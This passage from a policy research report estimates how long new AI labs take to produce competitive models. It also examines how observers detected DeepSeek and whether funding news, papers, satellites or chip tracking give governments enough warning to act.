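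Funding rounds have also grown, so passing any fixed funding threshold is now a weaker signal. Radical Ventures finds that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT, and that neolabs raised roughly seven times as much in one recent year. By 2026, a round the size of Anthropic's first would have been small for a lab with famous founders.

At least five younger labs already meet the $100 million rule:

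| Lab | Known for | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Humans& | AI that helps people collaborate | $480 million |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | $1.03 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion |
| Recursive Superintelligence | AI that improves itself | $650 million |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, formerly of Google | $1.2 billion |

Recursive Superintelligence had fewer than 30 employees and no product when it emerged in May 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). The sum for Discovery Loop comes from a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Core Automation, whose founder Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026, may become a sixth case, but The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* gives no funding figure.

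None of the five has reached 24 months. The hit rate under the loose test, now 33 per cent, will fall to 21 per cent if none of them produces a competitive model by then and rise to 57 per cent if all of them do.

### A survival estimate

Leaving out labs that are still working toward their first competitive model makes the average lead time look too short, because slow labs are the most likely to be unfinished. Counting their current ages as final lead times also understates the average, but by less.

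Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they usually handle it with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. Applied to AI labs, it estimates the share that still have no competitive model after t months:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Each month up to t in which a lab passes the test contributes one factor. In each factor, d is the number of labs that pass that month, and n is the number still under observation that had not passed before then. A right-censored lab counts in n only up to its present age. The median lead time is the first month at which S falls to 50 per cent or below.

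This calculation uses the strict test because the loose test depends on two unconfirmed results. It covers the nine labs in the signal table plus DeepSeek and Moonshot. Five of these eleven labs have passed, after 15, 17, 20, 30 and 34 months, a median of 20.

Adding the three labs still at work raises the median time to a competitive model from 20 months to 30. Of the eight labs, three reach that point at 15, 17 and 20 months, which leaves 62.5 per cent without a competitive model. Thinking Machines leaves the count at 26 months, so four labs remain when Anthropic succeeds at 30. The share without a competitive model then falls to 62.5 × 3/4, or about 47 per cent, which is below half for the first time.

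Inflection, Adept and Character.AI need different treatment. Dropping them from the calculation on the day they gave up would imply that they had the same chance of success afterwards as everyone else. They had essentially none, so they stay in n permanently. This gives the following calculation for all eleven labs:

| Months | What happens | Labs in n | Share without a competitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
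| 15 | Mistral passes | 11 | 10/11 = 91 per cent |
| 17 | xAI passes | 10 | 91 × 9/10 = 82 per cent |
| 20 | DeepSeek passes | 9 | 82 × 8/9 = 73 per cent |
| 26 | Thinking Machines drops out | 8 | 73 per cent |
| 30 | Anthropic passes | 7 | 73 × 6/7 = 62 per cent |
| 30 | SSI drops out | 6 | 62 per cent |
| 32 | Reflection drops out | 5 | 62 per cent |
| 34 | Moonshot passes | 4 | 62 × 3/4 = 47 per cent |

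The median is now 34 months, and it depends on Moonshot alone. With one more failed lab in the sample, the final share would be 52.5 per cent and there would be no median.

Including DeepSeek and Moonshot also makes the result too optimistic. They are in the sample because they succeeded, while unknown labs that started in the same way and failed are absent. Excluding these two leaves only the nine labs that met the signal rule. About 65 per cent of those still have no strict pass at 30 months, and none has passed later than that. The 20-month median therefore describes only the labs that succeeded, and when a new lab meets the rule, an observer has no good reason to expect a strict pass in about 20 months.

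### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch's forecasts are more pessimistic than the survival estimate. In August 2026, FutureSearch published a median date for each of six neolabs to first have a frontier model, along with a range meant to contain the true date with 80 per cent probability.

| Lab | Median date | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
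| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines Lab | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The median for SSI implies a lead time of almost seven years, measured from Sutskever's departure from OpenAI. But FutureSearch (2026) set a much higher standard than either test used here. It requires a lab to have a model in the top five of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. An unreleased model counts if credible reporting and at least one independent expert establish that it is comparable to the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. On 6 August, versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models held all five places. Kimi K3, which Moonshot had announced three weeks earlier, was not in the top five,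 though it easily passes the strict test used here.

FutureSearch told its forecasters to give late dates to labs that were likely to be acquired or closed. This makes sense for the same reason that Adept stays in the survival calculation, but it means that a lab with a median of 2038 may be slow, likely to cease to exist, or pursuing other aims. FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to use mainly other companies' models. It also notes that success by AMI Labs, which works on models of the physical world, would barely show on a text leaderboard.

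FutureSearch's reasoning about SSI shows why its forecast dates are late. Even with the Nvidia deal, FutureSearch expects SSI to need at least one very large training run on unfamiliar hardware, while established labs train larger models and learn from their customers. SSI's secrecy could also delay outside confirmation for years. However, the written argument ends with a median of early 2029, about two years before the date in the published table, which is a reason to treat the medians as rough.

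Most of FutureSearch's forecasts about these labs are still open:

| Forecast | Probability or median | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SSI releases or announces anything in 2026 | 8 per cent | Open, nothing published |
| SSI shows nothing in public through 2028 | 42 per cent | Open |
| Thinking Machines has a model in the index's top ten before 2028 | 6 per cent | Open |
| Reflection has the top open-weight model before 2028 | 11 per cent | Open |
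| Reflection releases the weights of its flagship model | 25 January 2027 | Resolved, 16 October 2026 |

The estimate for SSI was 38 per cent in August and fell to 8 per cent after the rumoured release failed to appear. If SSI publishes something by the end of 2028, FutureSearch thinks it is more likely to be a paper or demonstration (30 per cent) than a model that people can use (21 per cent).

The 6 per cent figure for Thinking Machines in FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and $50B Round* still looks reasonable after the lab's newest releases. FutureSearch reports that the lab's best model scored 30.6 on the index in November, while the model in tenth place scored 55.3.

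The one forecast that has resolved predicted too late a date. Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, one day after the start of the forecast's 80 per cent range. FutureSearch had reasoned that Reflection's main computing capacity only came online in June and that nobody could fit a frontier pretraining run and post-training into a single quarter. Reflection needed about four months, helped by a pretraining run much smaller than GPT-4's. Beam may not have been the flagship, because The Information had reported plans for a larger model in early 2027. If that model is the flagship, the median could still prove accurate. One result is weak evidence about the other forecasts, especially those for the frontier, none of which was likely to resolve before late 2027.

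### When false alarms are worth accepting

Many investors share the pessimism. Radical Ventures, which has stakes in several neolabs, writes that most will not reach the frontier. In the article Low reposted, Ashu Garg of the investment firm Foundation Capital expects the "vast majority" to end up with something only slightly better than what exists. An investor can accept many failures if one success pays for the rest, and a government watching for new developers can likewise accept tracking many labs that fail if it also catches those that succeed.

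Suppose that watching one lab costs c, that the lab becomes competitive with probability p, and that having watched it then prevents a loss of L. Watching is worthwhile if

p × L > c

For watching to be worthwhile, the loss from missing a lab has to be more than three times the cost of watching one if the hit rate is 33 per cent, four and a half times if it is 22 per cent, and about 60 times if it is two labs in 119. Even the last condition is easy to meet if watching means reading company filings, following the news and asking for an occasional meeting, because one small office could follow all 119 labs. It is harder to meet if every alarm triggers compulsory audits or a licence requirement, because most of that burden would fall on companies that never build anything dangerous. Officials might also stop taking alarms seriously after the first dozen turned out to be false.

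FutureSearch's main objection is to the size of L. It expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before any neolab has a serious model, in which case a late entrant would matter little. But its own ranges allow for a neolab to succeed earlier, with SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines each given at least a 10 per cent chance of a frontier model by July 2028. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be at least 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. They are probably linked, since all three labs are trying to catch the same leaders, so the probability may be lower, though not below 10 per cent. A top-five place is also far harder to reach than a model six or twelve months behind the frontier, which could already be capable enough to concern a government.

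## Would an observer have noticed at the time?

DeepSeek is the best-documented test of whether observers recognise a new lab in time, because it left public traces for 21 months before its R1 model surprised investors and much of the US government in January 2025. A Chinese business journalist took the lab seriously within six weeks. AI specialists abroad took about 13 to 15 months, and there is little public sign that US policymakers took it seriously before R1.

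### What the public could know about DeepSeek

By late May 2023, anyone who read Chinese could learn most of what mattered. The hedge fund High-Flyer announced on 11 April that it would build large AI models. Six weeks later, the business publication Waves printed an interview with the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) reported that the fund owned about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and had named its new lab DeepSeek. Liang said the lab was aiming for artificial general intelligence, and that it would replicate GPT-4 and study how that model worked.

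DeepSeek's chips alone should have made observers watch it. Yu cites another Chinese publication's count that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, the number commonly regarded in the industry as the minimum for training a large model from scratch. DeepSeek was the only lab outside the big technology companies with that many, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a later interview. Liang told Yu that a fund interested purely in trading would need only a few chips, so the size of the cluster suggested that High-Flyer wanted it for something else.

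Observers also had reasonable grounds for ignoring the lab. Dozens of Chinese companies seemed to be announcing large models, and Liang had never built one. He filled his core technical positions mainly with new graduates and people a year or two out of university. Venture capitalists he had approached were wary of funding research without a product. Yu told him that some people thought a trading fund's talk of AI was a way to draw attention to its real business.

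Later traces were harder to dismiss:

| Date | Public trace | Months since first signal |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, with a technical paper and very low prices | 13 |
| July 2024 | Liang's second interview with Waves | 15 |
| August 2024 | A paper describing High-Flyer's cluster | 16 |
| Late 2024 | A preview of the R1 reasoning model | 19–20 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, with a technical report | 20 |
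| January 2025 | R1 and a free chatbot app | 21 |

The prices deserved the most attention from investors. DeepSeek charged one yuan per million tokens for V2, about a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo according to ChinaTalk's translation. When technology shares fell eight months later, investors mainly worried that DeepSeek could build good models very cheaply, which V2's price had already given them reason to suspect.

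### Who noticed, and when

Five days after V2 came out, its Chinese competitor Zhipu, now called Z.ai, cut its prices, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. These cuts are better evidence than praise that rivals took V2 seriously, because they cost the companies money.

The praise came from specialists abroad. The chief analyst at the consultancy SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek's V2 paper might be the best of the year, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab had hired "inscrutable wizards". Both comments appear in the Waves interview of July 2024, so they were made by then. ChinaTalk's introduction to the translation, which calls DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch", was out by 31 December 2024, when ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed it. Kevin Xu, who writes a technology newsletter, recalls in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*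 that he covered the lab just after New Year, once he had read the V3 report.

Some academics may have noticed much earlier. On a Hoover Institution podcast (2025), the political scientist Amy Zegart described meeting with Stanford computer scientists a couple of weeks after the shock. She said none of the AI faculty were surprised, because they had been following DeepSeek for a couple of years, which taken literally means almost since its founding. But this is a recollection, and people easily overestimate in hindsight how much they had foreseen. What the faculty knew also doesn't seem to have reached the people who were surprised.

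Most investors had not noticed DeepSeek before its chatbot launched. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes a global sell-off in technology shares after the launch. In clips collected for Tech Policy Press' *DeepSeek Prompts a Rethink*, broadcasters spoke of a possible $1 trillion loss. Until the previous week, Liang had been "a relatively unknown figure", according to Fortune (2025).

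The US government was apparently no better prepared. In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Meyer (2025) judged that the Trump administration, then a week in office, seemed to have been caught off guard. Zegart said that the CIA was surprised too. The first measures were narrow. According to GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?*, NASA, the Navy and Congress banned DeepSeek from their devices, while Italy banned it for the general public.

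Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, told Congress in April 2025 that the government had been surprised by DeepSeek because of a failure of analysis. In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's research was public and its use of American chips was known, yet its impact "caught Washington off guard". Officials initially had only DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do. Fist wanted a government team with experience of frontier models that could predict the abilities of unreleased models from research papers, code and other indirect evidence.

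The size of the reaction is a poor measure of how far DeepSeek had advanced. Fist put its best models about eight months behind the leading US models, counting from when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reportedly finished training. The general index gives a smaller gap for V3. By either estimate, DeepSeek caused the shock by coming close to the frontier, without overtaking it.

The dates give a rough detection lag for each group:

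| Observers | Evidence that they took DeepSeek seriously | Detection lag (months) | Warning time before V3 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese business press | Interview of May 2023 | 1 | 19 |
| AI specialists abroad | Praise for V2, May to July 2024 | 13–15 | 5–7 |
| US policymakers and most investors | Reaction to R1, January 2025 | 21 | None |

The last row describes institutions, but individual officials may well have followed DeepSeek earlier without affecting policy. The middle row is less reassuring than it looks, because specialists recognised DeepSeek from a finished model, V2. If V2 had scored slightly higher, it would have counted as DeepSeek's first competitive model, and specialists would have had no warning.

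The United States has since acquired some of the analytical capacity Fist asked for, as CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows. But testing a famous lab's latest model is easier than identifying the next unknown lab.

### The lag for better-known labs

Labs with famous founders are easier to recognise, and the signal rule gives one way to estimate the lag for them. A cautious observer who followed the rule would start to take a lab seriously on the day a qualifying sum of $100 million or more became public. The next table applies the rule to the labs that have or may have passed the loose test.

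| Lab | Months from first signal until the rule is met | Months until first model to pass the loose test | Warning time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 20, unconfirmed | 18 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| xAI | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Reflection AI | 12 | 31, unconfirmed | 19 |
| DeepSeek | Never met | 20 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI | Never met | 28 | 0 |

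The median lead time of these eight labs is 21 months and the median warning time is 10, so waiting for a lab to meet the rule uses up about half of the notice. The lag is similar across all nine labs that met the rule, including those that never became competitive, with a median of nine months.

These lags depend on how much evidence the observer requires. Elon Musk could clearly pay for chips even without a funding announcement, so an observer who took xAI seriously from its launch would have had 13 months' warning instead of 8. Someone who reacted to the founders' resignations could have started tracking Anthropic and Thinking Machines almost immediately, but would have had to follow many more people, most of whom will never start a competitive lab. The zeros for DeepSeek and Moonshot assume that the observer uses no other source of information.

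### Departures, filings, job advertisements and funding

When a new lab's founder is well known, as Dario Amodei and Mira Murati were, the earliest useful sign is their departure from their previous employer. Proposals for monitoring AI make surprisingly little use of departures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance, but only two include monitoring where researchers work.

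Resignations from American labs would not have revealed DeepSeek, however. Zegart and a research assistant looked up the 223 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers and found good information on 201. More than half had never trained outside China. Only 49 had spent time in the United States, mostly for a single year. High-Flyer also lent some of its staff to the new lab, and an internal transfer produces no resignation.

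Departures are often misleading signals, though nobody has counted how many are. Even among the nine labs that met the signal rule, fewer than half are known for certain to have passed the loose test. The success rate for resignations alone must be far lower, since most people who resign do not found a lab.

Company filings can also come early. xAI registered in Nevada four months before its launch. But DeepSeek registered three months after High-Flyer's announcement, so its filing gave no extra warning. An outsider normally can't learn from a filing what the company will build or how much money it has. Almost every new registration would be a false alarm for someone looking for frontier labs, so filings are more useful for confirming a rumour than for finding new labs.

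Job advertisements can reveal more about the work, since a lab that wants to pretrain a large model needs people who can run thousands of chips at once, and they can appear before the launch. Liang told Yu that hiring had started at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular, about four months before High-Flyer's announcement. If the fund advertised those jobs publicly, the advertisements were the first signal, and DeepSeek's lead time was closer to 24 months than 20. Few outsiders would have drawn the right conclusion from them, because a trading fund that relied on machine learning had always hired such people. Companies that only adapt other firms' models advertise for many of the same skills, so job advertisements must also produce many false alarms.

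Funding reports are easier to interpret and harder to miss. In the cases where the signal rule worked, they came between 6 and 25 months before the first model to pass the loose test. But an observer relying on them would miss any lab that does not need outside investors. DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, and Liang said in 2024 that its problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips. Funding reports also produce many false alarms, since the neolabs have raised large sums but produced few competitive models.

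### Chip orders, papers and anonymous models

A large chip purchase is a strong sign of ambition, but the buyer's purpose can be unclear for years. High-Flyer built its cluster of 10,000 chips in 2021, two years before it announced a lab. Liang recalled that most people did not understand the investment at the time. Other labs have placed orders much later in the process, as Reflection did with its largest contracts.

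Outsiders also struggle to find out how many chips a lab has, even when the lab is getting wide attention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the company trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. ChinaTalk quoted Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whose best guess was that DeepSeek had upwards of 50,000 chips of the same generation. After R1 came out, CSET's *Worth Knowing* gave his estimate as at least 20,000. DeepSeek's published cost for V3 doesn't settle the question, because it covers the rental price of the chip hours used in training and leaves out what the company spent on buying chips, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

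Orders can overstate a lab's plans too, as they would have for the start-ups that rented more servers than they needed in 2026.

Papers give much firmer evidence of skill. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024), published in August 2024, described High-Flyer's cluster in detail, including its network switches, roughly 1,250 computing nodes and nearly 200 storage servers. It reported about 83 per cent of the computing performance of Nvidia's standard system at around 60 per cent of the cost per server. A technical reader could have concluded that DeepSeek knew how to run a large cluster and had found ways to do it cheaply. The paper appeared four months before V3, but three years after High-Flyer had built the cluster.

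Papers are an incomplete source of warning because labs choose what to publish. SSI has published nothing since it was founded, and many American companies now keep their methods secret. Papers also need an expert reader. DeepSeek's papers were public, but most of the people who understood them did not advise governments. Papers should have a lower rate of false alarms than funding reports, since a lab cannot describe a working training system convincingly without having built one. However, a lab can publish good research and still fail to produce a competitive model.

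An anonymous model on a public leaderboard is close to certain evidence that somebody has trained a model, and users can try it. By then most of the work is done, and release is likely to be days or weeks away. Because the listing doesn't name the developer, a strong model could just as well come from OpenAI or Google as from a newcomer. Labs that don't test in public don't provide this evidence.

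### Permits and satellite images

A lab that builds its own data centre needs permits, a power supply and months of construction, all of which leave traces. These traces are most useful for measuring a lab that observers already know about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Memphis's public utility published a satellite image of the Colossus site in July 2024. The utility had marked an 8-megawatt substation and the location of a future 150-megawatt one. Anyone who saw the image could tell, about seven months before Grok 3, that xAI was planning something very large. But when the image was published, xAI had already been public for a year, and Grok-2 was only a month away.

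Permits can also be a poor guide to a site's size. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. Grok 3 was already out by then. xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained, and an image from October 2025 shows 12.

Satellite images help check a company's claims. The same study follows the construction of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from earlier that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase. An observer who relied on the company's announcements would have expected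 the computing power more than a year too early.

Finding an unknown site is much harder. An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, showed two construction yards in Ajman, but nothing in it indicated that they would become a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, even very large ones. Recent high-resolution images also cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each, which makes a broad search expensive.

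Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites. They measure size in H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and assume that nobody is trying to hide the site:

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Data centres worldwide above that power | Detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Mostly possible |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,325–30,000 | Much harder |
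| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | Infeasible |

Detection depends mainly on cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building, while a smaller site can use the kind found on ordinary commercial buildings. The utility's records would also show a steady 10-megawatt load, but cryptocurrency mines, factories and hospitals can produce one too.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study. In that study, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than the classifier. The result does not necessarily contradict the Federation of American Scientists, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one.

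DeepSeek's known clusters were below the limit. An and colleagues estimate that a computing node draws 2,500 watts, so 1,250 nodes would draw about 3.1 megawatts, not counting storage and cooling. One of the four sites that the classifier missed had 3.2 megawatts. The cluster that trained V3 probably drew no more power. Aaron Scher's earlier report with Lisa Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 2,048 chips of similar power would draw about 2.7 megawatts. On this evidence, satellites would probably not have found the cluster behind the model that made DeepSeek competitive.

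### Buildings and their tenants

Even a complete map of data centres would not identify every AI lab, because many labs rent computing power from cloud providers. Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI is looking for more sites, but it warns that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use. AI companies' agreements with cloud providers are sometimes secret.

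A new lab that rents its chips has no land, turbines or cooling towers of its own. The chips may sit in a building that has been on Epoch AI's map for years, next to those of a hundred other customers. The 10,500 chips that Reflection used for Beam were each much more powerful than an H100, so a single building holding them all should be large enough to detect by satellite. But most cloud providers are expanding in 2026, and an image of a site belonging to one of Reflection's suppliers would show only that the provider had expanded.

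Tracing chips to their owners works better than tracing them to buildings, but it has the same limitation. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Many of these chips belong to cloud providers but are used by others, so an observer can learn little from the count about a lab that rents its chips.

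Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a small part of the world's supply, but would be enough for almost 500 clusters with as many chips as the one that trained V3.

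Satellite and chip data still help narrow down what a lab could do. If a start-up claims to be training a model on 100,000 chips, observers can look for who has a building with room for them. But they need to know the lab's name first, and they usually learn it from a resignation, a funding report or a paper.

### Labs that do not seek attention

Nearly every lab in the cohort sought publicity, because founders needed it to recruit researchers and persuade investors. Most of the useful traces come from those efforts. Even SSI, the most secretive of the group, announced its existence in June 2024, the month after Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, and has made its funding public. The cohort also includes only labs that outsiders eventually discovered. For both reasons, the measured warning times are too long to apply to a project that avoids attention.

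DeepSeek is the closest the cohort comes to such a project. It sought no publicity from investors, Liang gave only two interviews in two years, and it gave US policymakers the least warning of any lab for which there is good evidence. But it published its model weights and methods, partly because, as Liang explained, openness earns a company respect and appeals to researchers. Almost everyone abroad who noticed DeepSeek in 2024 did so because of something it had chosen to publish. Without V2 and its paper, they could easily have taken as long to notice it as the US government did.

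A state-backed project would have even less reason to leave these traces. It could have money and staff from the beginning, without needing to attract investors or customers. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is trying to hide it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests supplementing technical methods with human sources, including whistleblowers, unintentional leaks and interviews by international inspectors. Ordinary outside observers can read about public leaks, but they cannot conduct inspections or run spies.

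The cohort's warning times are best read as an upper limit for a project of this kind. The gap between that limit and the true figure is unknown, because the only labs with public dates are those that let themselves be found. If the project also kept its finished model to itself, outside observers might get no warning.

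## Is the warning long enough to act on?

A warning is useful only if it gives an authority enough time to bring a measure into force. The eight labs that have or may have passed the loose test gave a median of ten months' warning before release. Recent AI laws took 12 to 51 months to come into force, so an authority that starts drafting a law when it notices a new lab will normally be too late. Export controls and voluntary agreements have been much quicker. A law already in force can be quicker still, if it covers a lab with no product and no income.

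### How long real measures took

The table counts from the first public text of each measure to the day its duties applied.

| Measure | First public text | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export rules | 7 October 2022 | 7–21 October 2022 | Under 1 |
| Revised chip export rules | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 1 |
| US reporting duty for large training runs | 30 October 2023 | 28 January 2024 | 3 |
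| White House accord with six companies (voluntary) | 29 September 2026 | First deadlines, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | 3–4 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2 August 2025 | 51 |

Export controls come first in the table because the US Commerce Department can issue them without a vote in Congress. The true response time was longer, because officials prepared the 2022 rules in private and the first version left a gap. It restricted only chips that were fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, with slower connections, for Chinese customers. The department took a year to close the gap, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

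A case from 2026 shows the same difference between issuing a measure and deciding to act. On 23 November the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, 25 days after a New York Times story about the company. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025.

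The EU's figure of 51 months depends partly on when the count starts. The original proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and negotiators agreed on those duties only in December 2023, 20 months before they applied. Even 20 months is twice the median warning. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complains that political institutions move too slowly for AI, which went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

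California's 12 months can be disputed in the same way. Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53 in July 2025, six months before they took effect. But in February 2024 he had introduced a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Counting from that bill's introduction, California needed 23 months. In New York, more than half of the 22 months came after the governor signed the law, although developers must register from November 2026. Illinois has allowed even more time, with independent audits starting in 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*, a guide to the new rules.

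Congress has not passed a comparable law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects more bills after the midterm elections but calls their timing uncertain because the two parties will share power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of three serious bills. Even if it passed, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though its emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

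### Quicker steps

An official can call a lab's founders the day after reading about them. The call has no legal force, but the official can learn what the lab plans to train and when, which is most of what an outside observer would otherwise have to guess.

An agreement to test models before release takes longer. The US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, announced its first such agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The government had announced the institute itself only ten months earlier, so an established body should be faster. The White House accord suggests a lower limit of about three months. According to press reports collected in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea at a state dinner and circulated a draft, and within about a week Donald Trump and six companies had signed it. The text set no timeline, but two months later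 the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Some new labs have signed voluntary agreements before releasing a competitive model. Inflection was among the first seven companies to sign the Biden administration's safety commitments in July 2023, four months before it released Inflection-2. Mistral and xAI signed similar commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Mistral released its first model to pass the strict test two months later, and xAI did so three months later. But recruitment can be slow. The Biden commitments had 15 signatories by the end of 2023, and Apple joined only in July 2024, according to the White House (2024).

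A willing supplier could add a condition to a chip or cloud contract within weeks of a warning. Lau and colleagues record that within about a month of the Megaspeed story breaking, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. The best time to add a condition is when the lab needs the contract signed. Reflection signed its largest computing contracts in the summer of 2026 and released Beam in October, so a condition in them would have bound the company only a few months before release.

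### The subtraction

The time left to act before a model exists is the lead time minus the detection lag and the release delay. A lab with a lead time of 18 months, a detection lag of 5 months and a release delay of 3 months leaves 10 months. That is long enough to negotiate a test agreement, but too short for a rule that takes 12 months to make. With an agreement in place, testers can use the three months before release to examine the finished model.

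| Case | Lead time | Detection lag | Release delay | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab in the example | 18 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Fast lab | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| New lab using open weights | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Established company using open weights | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The fast lab has Mistral's lead time and detection lag under the loose test. The lead times for open weights come from the shortest path and from Cognition's work on SWE-2. The release delays in the last three rows are assumptions, as is the lag for the new lab using open weights.

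Five months is enough time to reach a test agreement if the talks go as quickly as those on the accord. But if observers needed five months to notice the fast lab, only two months would remain, enough for a call and perhaps a contract condition. The last row is optimistic because it assumes somebody starts watching the right company on the day the open weights appear. Thousands of companies could download the weights, so an authority would do better to test the original open model and ask what others could add to it.

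For the eight real labs, subtracting a release delay of three months from the median warning leaves seven.

### What a duty to notify adds

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, or after the developer knows that it will. The second condition makes the notice useful as a warning, because a lab normally plans the size of a run before starting it.

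On the typical path, pretraining begins ten months after the founders start work, and release follows seven months later. A lab that realised at the start of pretraining that it would cross the threshold would have to notify the Commission six and a half months before release. This notice would come no earlier than the signal from funding reports, since the nine labs that met the signal rule did so after a median of nine months. But it is much more reliable than a funding report, because it shows that a large training run is coming and not only that the lab could afford one. Adept's small published models would not have triggered a notice, so that false alarm would have been avoided.

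A lab can still delay its notice by claiming that it did not expect to reach the threshold. If a run the size of Inkling's, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, lasts 90 days at a steady pace, it crosses the threshold on day 82. The two-week deadline for notice then falls on day 96, six days after pretraining ends.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 could have given earlier notice. It required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required them to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which could have revealed a lab's hardware before any training. The 10,500 chips that Reflection later used for Beam have a combined rated speed of about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, about a quarter of that threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

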